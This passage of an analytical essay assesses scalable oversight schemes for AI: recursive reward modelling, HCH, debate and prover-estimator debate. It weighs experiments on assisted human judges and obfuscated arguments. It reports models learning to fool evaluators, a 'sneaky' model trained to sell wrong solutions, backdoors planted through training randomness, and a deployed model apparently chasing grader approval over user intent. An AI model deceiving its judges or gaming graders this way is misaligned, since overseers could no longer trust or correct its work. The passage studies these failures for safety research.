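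Chess models that better predicted human games before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it, and this relationship became tighter as Shen and colleagues used more computing power for reinforcement learning. Imitating people thus gave the models a better prior for finding moves they had rarely generated before.

The starting point can affect a model's range in another way. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly trained base model. Training the model on worked solutions first greatly increased pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly reduced it.

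Given these differences, reinforcement learning probably doesn't have one fixed effect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that it mainly makes a model more reliable on problems the model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its abilities. The letter-rewriting experiment fits this view, because the model had easier problems it could sometimes solve. The agents in recursive reward modelling would probably need a similar series of problems, and the judge's assistants would have to improve quickly enough to keep up with them.

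A model that stayed within its base model's range could still go beyond any single human, because the base model learns from many people's writing and may combine ideas that no one person has put together. If reinforcement learning lets the model find such a combination in ten attempts instead of ten thousand, the scheme can reach more ideas within a fixed budget. The experiments also used fairly small models, so they don't show where the limit lies for the largest systems.

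## Can assisted humans recognise good ideas they would not have had?

A proposal that no human would have made is useful to recursive reward modelling only if the judge can tell that it is good. In round k, a person with help from the assistant A(k−1) judges the proposals of the newer agent A(k), and accepts a share e(k) of the bad ones. With each round, the assistant gets better at finding faults, but the agent gets better at producing both good work and bad work that looks good. So e(k) will rise unless assistance improves the judge at least as fast as bad proposals become harder to detect. If good ideas are rare, e(k) has to be extremely low, or most of what the judge accepts will be bad. A study of one group of people with one model measures e(k) in a single round, so it gives little evidence about how e(k) changes across rounds.

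### The case that judging research is easier than doing it

Jan Leike, first author on the 2018 proposal, defends recursive reward modelling in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that if evaluating work is easier than producing it, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an agent about as capable as the assistant. He doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely, but he thinks it only has to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems that do much of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

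Many of his examples come from everyday life, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers who can compare phones they couldn't build. For research, he uses an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet the committees made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of the papers.

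That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most papers are rejections. Suppose that each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing at random would then agree on

0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of them. Real reviewers covered about two-fifths of the distance from there to perfect agreement. This is a real signal for so little work, but agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right. Leike himself leaves open whether NeurIPS papers advance scientific knowledge, and claims only that it is easier to judge whether a paper will get in than to write one that does.

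He also considers what would follow if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce. Somebody who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find a solution independently. That would be bad even if no AI took part in the research. These consequences are a good reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but they are not evidence that it is.

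Leike gives several exceptions. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to mislead may also be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will find nothing wrong with the code. If it isn't safe to run a program before checking it, rewriting it may be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

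The evidence on assisted judges depends on how a mistake would be found. A test exposes some mistakes, and another person or a model can point out others. In other cases, only years of experience will show whether an idea was good.

### Ideas that a test can settle

People can accept an idea without understanding why it works if they have a reliable test for it. Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, each of which tries to fix one known fault in a small AI model, such as a tendency to deceive. Each one searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it for about half an hour on a single chip, and uses safety test scores to choose what to try next. Whether a fix works is also determined by those scores rather than by a person's judgement.

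*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research problems that already have measured experimental results. The best model did better than the experts.

With tests like these, a search can find ideas that people can use but had not thought of. The human's job is to decide whether the test measures what they care about, which can also be difficult. A model that scores well on a test for deception may still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover.

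### Ideas whose faults somebody can point out

Many tasks have no such test, but a person can recognise a mistake once somebody points it out. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries. People who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Leike was surprised that the model helped so much, since it was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He wondered whether the people had not been very careful, or whether even a fairly weak model is good at noticing stray flaws.

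The same project tested whether models recognise flaws that they don't mention. The researchers compared a model's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with its ability to describe the flaws when asked. The gap was surprisingly small, which suggests that the model left few of the flaws it recognised unmentioned. But the gap did not shrink in larger models, which Leike found worrying.

Finding more flaws doesn't always lead to better verdicts. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described a critic model that OpenAI trained on code where people had deliberately planted bugs. The critic became much better at finding these kinds of bugs. The researchers then asked people to judge whether programs written by a model were correct, without running them. People with the critic's help did slightly better on average, but the difference was small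 enough to be chance.

### Criticism of criticism

A person who can't judge an answer even with a critic's help may still be able to judge the critic. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others saw two people's answers and reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group also saw two of these critiques, and a fourth saw two critiques of the critiques as well.

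With successive stages of critique, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and finally 94%. On an English reading test it rose from 49% to 67%. Part of the gain came from extra labour, since each answer at the last stage draws on the work of seven people. When Wen and colleagues took a majority vote among seven direct answers, accuracy was 86% in mathematics and 57% in English. Critiques did better than voting for the same amount of work, but in mathematics voting alone would have provided about 20 points of the gain.

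Wen and colleagues then used harder questions, which two AI models answered better than the participants did, and replaced the earlier answers and critiques with the models' own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and size of model | Model alone | People alone | People who saw the model's answers | People who also saw its critiques | People who also saw its critiques of critiques |
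|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 46 | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 63 | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7 billion | 52 | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72 billion | 66 | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People with help beat the model alone in nearly every case, including on questions that were too hard for most of them. This is the most encouraging evidence here for recursive oversight. However, the last round of criticism lowered accuracy in three of the four settings. If each set had 64 questions, as the scores suggest, these changes amount to between one and five questions and could easily be chance.

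The people's lead over the model also shrank when the model was stronger. At their best stage in each case, they beat the smaller model's answers by 10 points in mathematics and 15 in English, but the larger model's by only 7 and 6. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, but recursive reward modelling depends on people keeping their lead as models improve.

The choice of questions probably also made the results look better. Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. A model that always gets a question wrong is likely to repeat the error in its critiques, so people most need to disagree with it on these questions.

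Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to find the right answer when every proposal is wrong. AI models acted as critics of their own answers to questions they usually got wrong. A model with 14 billion parameters chose correctly 56% of the time when one of two answers was right, but found the right answer only 1% of the time when both were wrong. People may do better, but a judge who mainly compares proposals can't be expected to supply an idea that none of them contains.

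In debate, two sides argue for opposing answers instead of criticising each other's criticism. Wen and colleagues describe the results of trials up to 2024 as mixed. Two studies that used questions about a text, one with AI participants and one with human participants, had promising results. A later study of a broader range of reasoning tasks found limited benefits.

### Help that spreads the model's mistakes

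An assisted judge may become more accurate just by copying the assistant more often, as long as the assistant is usually right. But copying also makes the judge less useful as a check. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 416 paid raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying, whether a planned action was unsafe, and whether a factual claim was true.

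Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's model Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The human answer to each question was the majority answer of three raters.

The table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 questions.

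| Help | Model wrong | People right on these, alone | People right on these, with help | Model right | People right on these, alone | People right on these, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 347 | 127 | 71 | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 366 | 132 | 80 | 634 | 493 | 565 |

With Gemini's help, people answered 645 questions correctly, compared with 625 without it, so a study that measured only overall accuracy would have found that the help worked. But they corrected only 80 of the model's mistakes, down from 132 when they worked alone. Sonnet's help reduced both the number of corrections and overall accuracy.

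Of these results, the effect on unsafe plans is closest to e(k), because a judge who misses an unsafe plan has accepted a bad proposal. People working alone let through about 10% of the unsafe plans. With help, they let through 19% in Sonnet's case and 15% in Gemini's.

This may be because people seldom picked the right answer when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other two was right. On the questions about lying, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they chose one of the three answers. Another possible reason is that Gemini answered nearly all the smaller questions in one set, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

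Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison between groups of raters does not show that the help caused the differences. The raters were not experts, and the results varied widely between tasks. On questions about bias, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, but on one set of factual questions, Sonnet's help lowered it by 26 points.

People got some questions right that the models got wrong. Someone who could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted raters would be right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues looked for a rule that could make this choice in 260 combinations of models, questions and confidence measures. The best rule for each combination still averaged 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better by itself.

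AI assistance may preserve more of what people know if it gives them evidence instead of a recommended answer. Shi and colleagues build on a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without a verdict. They also suggest asking people for a judgement before showing them any advice. Leike and colleagues' imagined assistants for the fantasy novel are closer to this approach, because they summarise the plot and describe the characters. But somebody still has to decide which evidence to show, and an assistant can mislead a judge by leaving something out.

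### When the judge's verdict is the reward

None of these studies trained a model to win over participants, as recursive reward modelling would, so they probably understate how often a judge would be wrong late in training. Leike expects that models will at some point learn to fool human evaluators. He also points out that Go programs far stronger than any human still have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, so a very capable assistant might have similar weaknesses.

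Training can make a model's work harder to check even when nobody rewards persuasion. In his 2024 talk, Leike described an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to an easy school mathematics problem was right. As researchers trained the model only to get correct answers, people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones.

Training three models together reversed this. An "honest" model was trained to solve each problem correctly and convince a small model that its solution was right. A "sneaky" model was trained to convince the small model of a wrong solution, and the small model learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, people judged the honest model's solutions more accurately and quickly, even though only the small model had judged solutions during training. However, the honest model solved far fewer problems than it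 could have.

This is good evidence that developers can train models to produce work that people can check. But the method needs problems with known answers, because it rewards the honest model for being right and the sneaky one for being wrong. For work that nobody can grade, developers would have to hope that a model keeps writing clearly even when an unclear answer would earn a higher reward.

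Something similar may already affect models that people use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it matches what we would expect from a model that had learned to seek a good verdict instead of doing the task.

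### Ideas that only experience can judge

New conceptual work is the hardest kind for an assisted judge to evaluate. A proposal for a new line of research may contain no error that anyone can identify and still produce nothing useful. AI safety researchers often have to forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet, or decide what a model believes, so they may have no result to check their work against for years.

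Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety experiments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them. When two researchers separately compared the same pair of proposals, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Baig and colleagues then had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Among judgements made with strong confidence, agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68%. The final test uses 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. So experts can recognise a clear difference in quality,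 but only after most of the comparisons are excluded.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Nearly all the others did no better than chance. Models often preferred the proposal that best answered the question that had prompted it, although they were told to judge its value as research. This mattered less when the two proposals answered different questions, and on those pairs Fable 5 reached 69% agreement. Its overall agreement also rose when it had more time to reason, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

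In this test the models judged alone, so it doesn't measure how much they would help a person. A model that can't pick the better proposal may still find earlier work that the person has missed. Baig and colleagues looked at why the researchers disagreed, and their results give some idea of what such help could achieve:

| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
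| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different experimental results | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

An assistant could probably help with misreadings, confusing text and missing knowledge, which together account for about a third of the disagreements. It would be less able to settle disagreements about what an experiment will find before someone runs it. Disagreements about what matters most may remain even after the results are known.

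The researchers also had only 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. They might have agreed more with more time. Agreement among experts is a stand-in for quality, as it was at NeurIPS. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which succeeded, so an idea whose value all ten researchers missed would count as a bad one.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature through 2025 in four areas of computer science, and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. Experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in the reviewers' estimates of how likely they were to succeed. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

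The study concludes that these ideas were probably weak rather than overlooked. That is plausible, and it fits the assumption that good ideas are rarer among stranger proposals. But the expert reviewers could only estimate the chance of success. A reviewer may give an idea a low score because it is bad or because it is unlike anything that has worked before, and the score would look the same in both cases. Somebody would have to carry out a fair number of the unusual proposals to find out how often the reviewers were wrong.

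Models seem to improve faster at the parts of research that are easier to judge. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A reviewer can often tell from the plan whether a design suits its question, but the value of a question may depend on what other researchers later do with the answer.

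Leike discusses a case in which even an excellent assistant would not be enough. Suppose an AI can predict in detail how a drug will affect the body but can't explain its predictions. It designs a new drug, and the judge has an assistant of similar ability. Neither the judge nor the assistant can give a reason to think the drug is safe, and a clinical trial would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling would not work well here, unless developers could safely train the AI on what happened to real patients.

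For computer code, Leike proposes rejecting anything that depends on a claim the model can't support, even if the claim is true. This protects the judge against both a deceptive model and an honest mistake. It also means giving up good ideas whose value nobody can yet explain, and Leike acknowledges that people might then have to do such work themselves.

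## What limits the division of a task into parts?

An assistant can check only the parts of an idea that someone asks it to check, so both schemes need people to divide tasks well. People divide the work of producing an answer in HCH, but only the work of evaluating one in recursive reward modelling.

Suppose a company wants a portable laser instrument that measures distances of up to 200 metres. In HCH, the person at the top might ask one copy to choose a laser, another to choose a chip, another to design the algorithm that calculates distance from reflected light, and another to find out what customers need. The person must then combine the replies into a working design. In recursive reward modelling, an agent proposes a complete design. Assistants separately check whether enough light returns from 200 metres, whether the beam is safe for people's eyes, whether the chip is fast enough,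 and what the instrument would cost. The judge then combines their findings into a rating.

The difference matters when the best choice for one part depends on the others. Suppose the task seems to need a laser twice as powerful as safety rules allow. A copy who knows only about lasers would report that no suitable laser exists. But if most of the noise comes from the detector, averaging four pulses halves the noise, so a laser with half the power can measure just as accurately. The instrument then takes a quarter as many measurements per second, and only someone who knows the customers can tell whether that is acceptable. An agent that designs the whole instrument can try such combinations, and the assistants only have to check the one it proposes.

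### What the judge leaves out

Omissions do more harm in recursive reward modelling than in HCH. If nobody in an HCH tree thinks about how long the laser will last, the design may still have an ordinary lifetime by luck. If the judge training an agent forgets to ask about lifetime, the agent's design may have a much shorter one. Running a laser above its intended current produces more light from a cheaper part, which improves the scores for range and cost. Training would therefore push the agent towards lasers that burn out quickly. This is why Leike and colleagues want the division of the evaluation to be exhaustive.

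Besides having another agent look for omissions, they suggest using later real-world results to judge a way of dividing the evaluation. If approved instruments keep failing after a month, somebody can add durability to the list of checks. This works for faults that appear soon and do little damage, but not for a fault that takes twenty years to appear.

Even a complete list of parts may not be enough, because some faults arise only when parts interact. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some interactions are easy to anticipate. In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent writes a research paper and an assistant checks whether the text accurately reflects the experimental results. An assistant would have to understand most of the design to find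 interactions that nobody anticipated, which conflicts with the need to keep its task narrow.

### Parts that do not stay separate

Engineers work with simplified descriptions of parts, which they call abstractions. The person who writes the algorithm may need to know only the laser's power and how often it fires. An abstraction leaks when someone working on another part turns out to need a detail it leaves out, such as how the laser's colour drifts as it warms up.

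Ten engineers can design a more complex instrument than any of them could alone, but they usually do it by constantly explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the task. One engineer with long experience of such teams thinks the project would collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each worked a tenth as long. Nobody would have time to learn enough about the other parts, and people would discover too late that they had divided the work badly.

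Production lines and competitive markets show that people can divide some tasks very well. A factory can buy screws from a company that knows nothing about its product, because both know what size the screws must be. But people often need long experience with a product to find divisions this clean, and they don't have that experience with a new kind of idea. A discovery may also depend on a hundred subproblems. If people cannot divide one of them without losing a crucial consideration, HCH may fail even though it can solve the other ninety-nine.

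Recursive reward modelling avoids this problem in production, but it always divides the evaluation between a person who knows what they want and an assistant who may know far more about the subject. A business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together face the same difficulty. The owner may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters legally, and the lawyer may not know the business well enough to ask about it. Somebody who understood both would probably write a better contract. Conversation helps, but the owner still needs to learn enough law to recognise which facts are relevant.

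### Would copies coordinate better than colleagues?

HCH resembles an enormous bureaucracy, and critics expect it to fail for similar reasons. Leike and colleagues make a similar but favourable comparison to a company in which managers only evaluate the people below them, with help from other teams. They argue that such a company could solve problems no single person could solve or even evaluate quickly.

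Defenders of HCH point out that copies of one person would avoid some of the difficulties of real organisations. Unlike employees, the copies would all share the same aims. A company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, so training costs rise with the number of staff. In HCH, developers could spend years perfecting one procedure, and every copy would then know it. HCH could also be far larger than any real organisation. If everyone asks two questions, 100 perfect rounds of training would produce a model that matches a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ (1.3 × 10³⁰) people.

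The argument from size is the weakest of these. Organisations generally coordinate worse as they grow, so we need a specific reason to expect the trend to reverse in very large trees. Extra levels also help only if a person with assistants does at least slightly better than one assistant alone. The shared procedure is a more convincing advantage, and critics accept that it is real. But somebody has to find a procedure that works, and Ought's relay trial, in which strangers passed a problem along in short turns, didn't use one carefully worked out beforehand.

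How much shared aims would help depends on why organisations are inefficient. Economists often attribute the inefficiency to conflicting interests. Employees hide information, claim credit for others' work and bargain for a larger share. Without these conflicts, most of the inefficiencies in economists' models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist at all. On this view, we can learn little about a tree of copies from evidence about real companies.

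A shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic provides some evidence for the opposite view. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough, then replaced most of their rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection a person took on. The charge helped because it quickly showed how much an outing was worth to each person, which the others hadn't known. It didn't work by catching cheats, since the housemates had trusted one another throughout.

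HCH would have the same problem with information. The copy choosing a laser may not know how much a slower measurement would cost the customer, even if it wants to help. Defenders reply that finding out only takes labour, which is nearly free in HCH. That reply is good when other copies can do the work and report a short result, such as a price, but less convincing when the person combining the answers has to understand the details, because extra copies don't give that person more time. Companies of around twenty people with mostly shared aims still have coordination problems, so shared aims probably remove only some of the difficulty.

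Credit assignment also becomes harder when many people contribute. If the instrument fails, somebody has to find out whether the fault was in the laser, the algorithm or the way the person at the top divided the task. The copies have little reason to blame one another, but they may still not know what went wrong. In recursive reward modelling, the agent can work out which design choices earned a high rating. But if the rating was wrong, the developer has to find out which assistant misled the judge, or which question the judge forgot to ask.

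### How persuasive errors spread

An error can also spread through the tree because it is persuasive. Suppose somebody far down the tree, instead of answering their question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Even if everyone involved is sincere, the person who receives this reply may find the argument convincing enough to pass on, and so may the next person.

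Suppose that one person in a million sends such a message in the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people described earlier. If each reader has a 50% chance of passing it on, about five messages will reach the top. If the chance is 10%, the probability that any message reaches the top is less than one in 10,000.

The result depends so strongly on persuasiveness because each extra level multiplies the number of people who might start a message by ten, but adds only one reader who might stop it. If readers pass on more than one such message in ten, adding levels makes the problem worse. The messages that reach the top will also tend to be the most persuasive, since readers are more likely to stop the others.

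Developers could warn the people in the tree about this and choose people who are hard to distract. They could also let them run experiments to test a surprising claim before passing it on. Experiments would help much less with conceptual questions that nobody can test quickly. In recursive reward modelling, fewer people may handle a false report from an assistant, but if the judge believes it, the reward model may learn the mistake and the next agent may then be trained on it.

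### The arithmetic of errors

Ordinary mistakes can also ruin a large divided task. Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 smaller answers that must all be right, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

One remedy is to ask three copies each question and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

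3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

The chance that all 1,000 majority answers are right is then about 99.7%. This assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, but copies of one person or model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to misread a question in the same way. The table shows what happens if all three copies make some of the same mistakes together.

| How the tree gets each answer | Chance that one answer is wrong | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
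|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.1% | 37% |
| Majority of three, with independent mistakes | 0.0003% | 99.7% |
| Majority of three, with a tenth of mistakes shared | 0.01% | 90% |
| Majority of three, with half of mistakes shared | 0.05% | 61% |

More votes hardly help once voters share most of the remaining mistakes. Repeating questions also takes many more people in a deep tree. If everyone in a ten-level tree asks each question three times, the lowest level needs 3⁹, or nearly 20,000, times as many people. Storing answers for reuse would reduce that number, but a mistake in a stored answer would reach everyone who looked it up.

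Recursive reward modelling has a similar problem across rounds of training. Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next agent. An initial error rate of 0.1% would grow to about 6% after ten rounds if each agent's rate were 1.5 times its assistant's, but would fall to about 0.01% if each were 0.8 times its assistant's. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to find and correct mistakes. If developers could show that errors stay within a bound at every round, they could argue by mathematical induction that the whole series of agents is trustworthy.

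### Flaws that nobody can find

So far we have assumed that somebody could find an error by checking the right step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which both AI debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Every step looks plausible, and there are so many steps that checking a random sample is unlikely to reveal the flaw.

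A simple example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. An honest debater uses a reliable test to show that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater says it is prime, chooses a number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but may not know which. Somebody who could always tell could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range, and finding a factor is much harder than showing that the number isn't prime.

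The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps on each side will probably find nothing wrong with either. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a flaw in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

The researchers were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string. They found they could construct obfuscated arguments for the wrong answer to every problem they had been studying. To do this, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions,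 the debater is either defending something true or can rely on many false claims that nobody has challenged.

The honest arguments were not obviously simpler. Two of them had 20 to 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. In one, the largest disagreement over any of the simplest claims was whether it was certain or 96% likely. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

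They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably reveal its flaws. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge can check 100. If one bad step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 bad steps to ruin the argument, the judge has a better than 60% chance of finding at least one of them when the argument is ruined.

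This gives debate far less reach than it had in the complexity proofs, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may also use random numbers.

Amplification may divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably, and the result can look just like a good division unless somebody unpacks the whole tree of subquestions. In recursive reward modelling, an assistant may correctly predict from experience that a proposed design is bad but be unable to find the fault. The judge must then either trust an unexplained prediction or approve a bad design.

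Writing out the whole argument is often infeasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short for an AI to carry out but still take far too many steps to write in a form people can judge. The AI may also rely on concepts or experience that people lack. Debate was supposed to let people examine a small part of such an argument and trust the rest, so obfuscation undermines its main purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists solving obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

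### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to solve the problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability that each claim is true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
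2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a human can judge.

The prover gains reward if it correctly predicts the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, and loses reward if it is wrong. An error shows up when one round's probabilities conflict with the previous round's, or when the final probabilities conflict with the human's judgement. The prover also gets an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator about the main question. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

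Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can judge that exactly one is false and assign each a 10% chance of being false. The prover gains only by pointing to a probability that is badly wrong. Whichever subclaim it picks will probably be true, in which case the estimator was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the error in the next round will be at most about one percentage point. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the flaw.

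But a dishonest estimator could use the same probabilities against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs all of them, the estimator can say that exactly one is false. By that estimate the main claim is certainly false, yet each subclaim's probability is only ten percentage points too low, so the honest prover can point only to small errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest prover to have a stable argument. A division is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way. In the example with ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10.

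An argument from separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on that majority. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority. If they picked them at random, each favourable study would have a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would be certain to fail. The conclusion's chance of failing would be four times each favourable study's chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

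Stability also determines how much training the method needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that developers would have to run on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal from an argument with d levels. An argument with ten levels and three subclaims under each claim has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, simple claims at the bottom. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 3, and training needs about as many debates as there are simple claims. If all the subclaims are true and each claim needs only two of its three, ρ is 1.5, and training needs on the order of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, debates.

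The main theorem shows that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer the subclaims correctly. It also shows that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's reward low on average, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated. So a prover with an unstable argument loses whether its conclusion is true or false. This protects people from being misled, but it also means the scheme rejects some good ideas that both AI systems can tell are right.

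One factor in the estimator's work is 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims under each claim. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide each claim into only a few subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. It therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find one.

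### How often are good arguments stable?

Prover-estimator debate is a poor fit for mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check mathematical subclaims and using debate for the less precise ones. Conclusions from experiments fit better if they rest on many separate results. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a prover can make an argument stable by taking majority votes among independent pieces of evidence, but they question whether a human judge can tell if the pieces are independent. Ten studies that use the same faulty instrument may count as only one, just as three copies who share a mistake do.

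In a comment on their post, Barnes doubted that the method solved her original examples, because it excludes arguments that need every step to be correct. She was discussing an earlier definition of stability, which three new co-authors corrected in 2026 after finding an error in the main theorem, but long chains of necessary steps still do badly under the new definition. Barnes was more hopeful that obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct in practice, or that researchers could find a way to tell when a debater would have noticed a flaw.

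The method also requires the prover and the estimator to know roughly the same things. Irving wrote in the discussion that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator could not defend against. This is a problem for recursive reward modelling, where an older agent usually helps to judge a newer and more capable one. Leike and colleagues allow the two agents to be copies of the same model in different roles, which would fit the requirement better. But copies have the same blind spots, so a mistake that neither can detect would not be penalised.

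A commenter asked what would happen if the human judges had a consistent bias, such as rating every gloomy claim as improbable. Irving replied that such errors could make the result unsafe even if the debate worked perfectly. He was particularly concerned about the plan to use AI for safety research, since people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to follow the method on questions about long texts. They used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with larger models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

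Guan and Hou attribute the failure partly to a mismatch between the method's incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning, and say the failure doesn't refute the theory. The result is weak evidence about today's strongest models, which are far more capable than those tested. The experiment also didn't test the method's main promise, because the debates were too shallow to hide a flaw among many steps and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

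## What have experiments with divided tasks found?

A good way to check arguments doesn't help much if nobody can divide the task well. Researchers have tried dividing tasks among people and, more recently, among language models. These experiments differ in who chose the division, which matters because finding a good division may be most of the difficulty.

### Ten minutes per programmer

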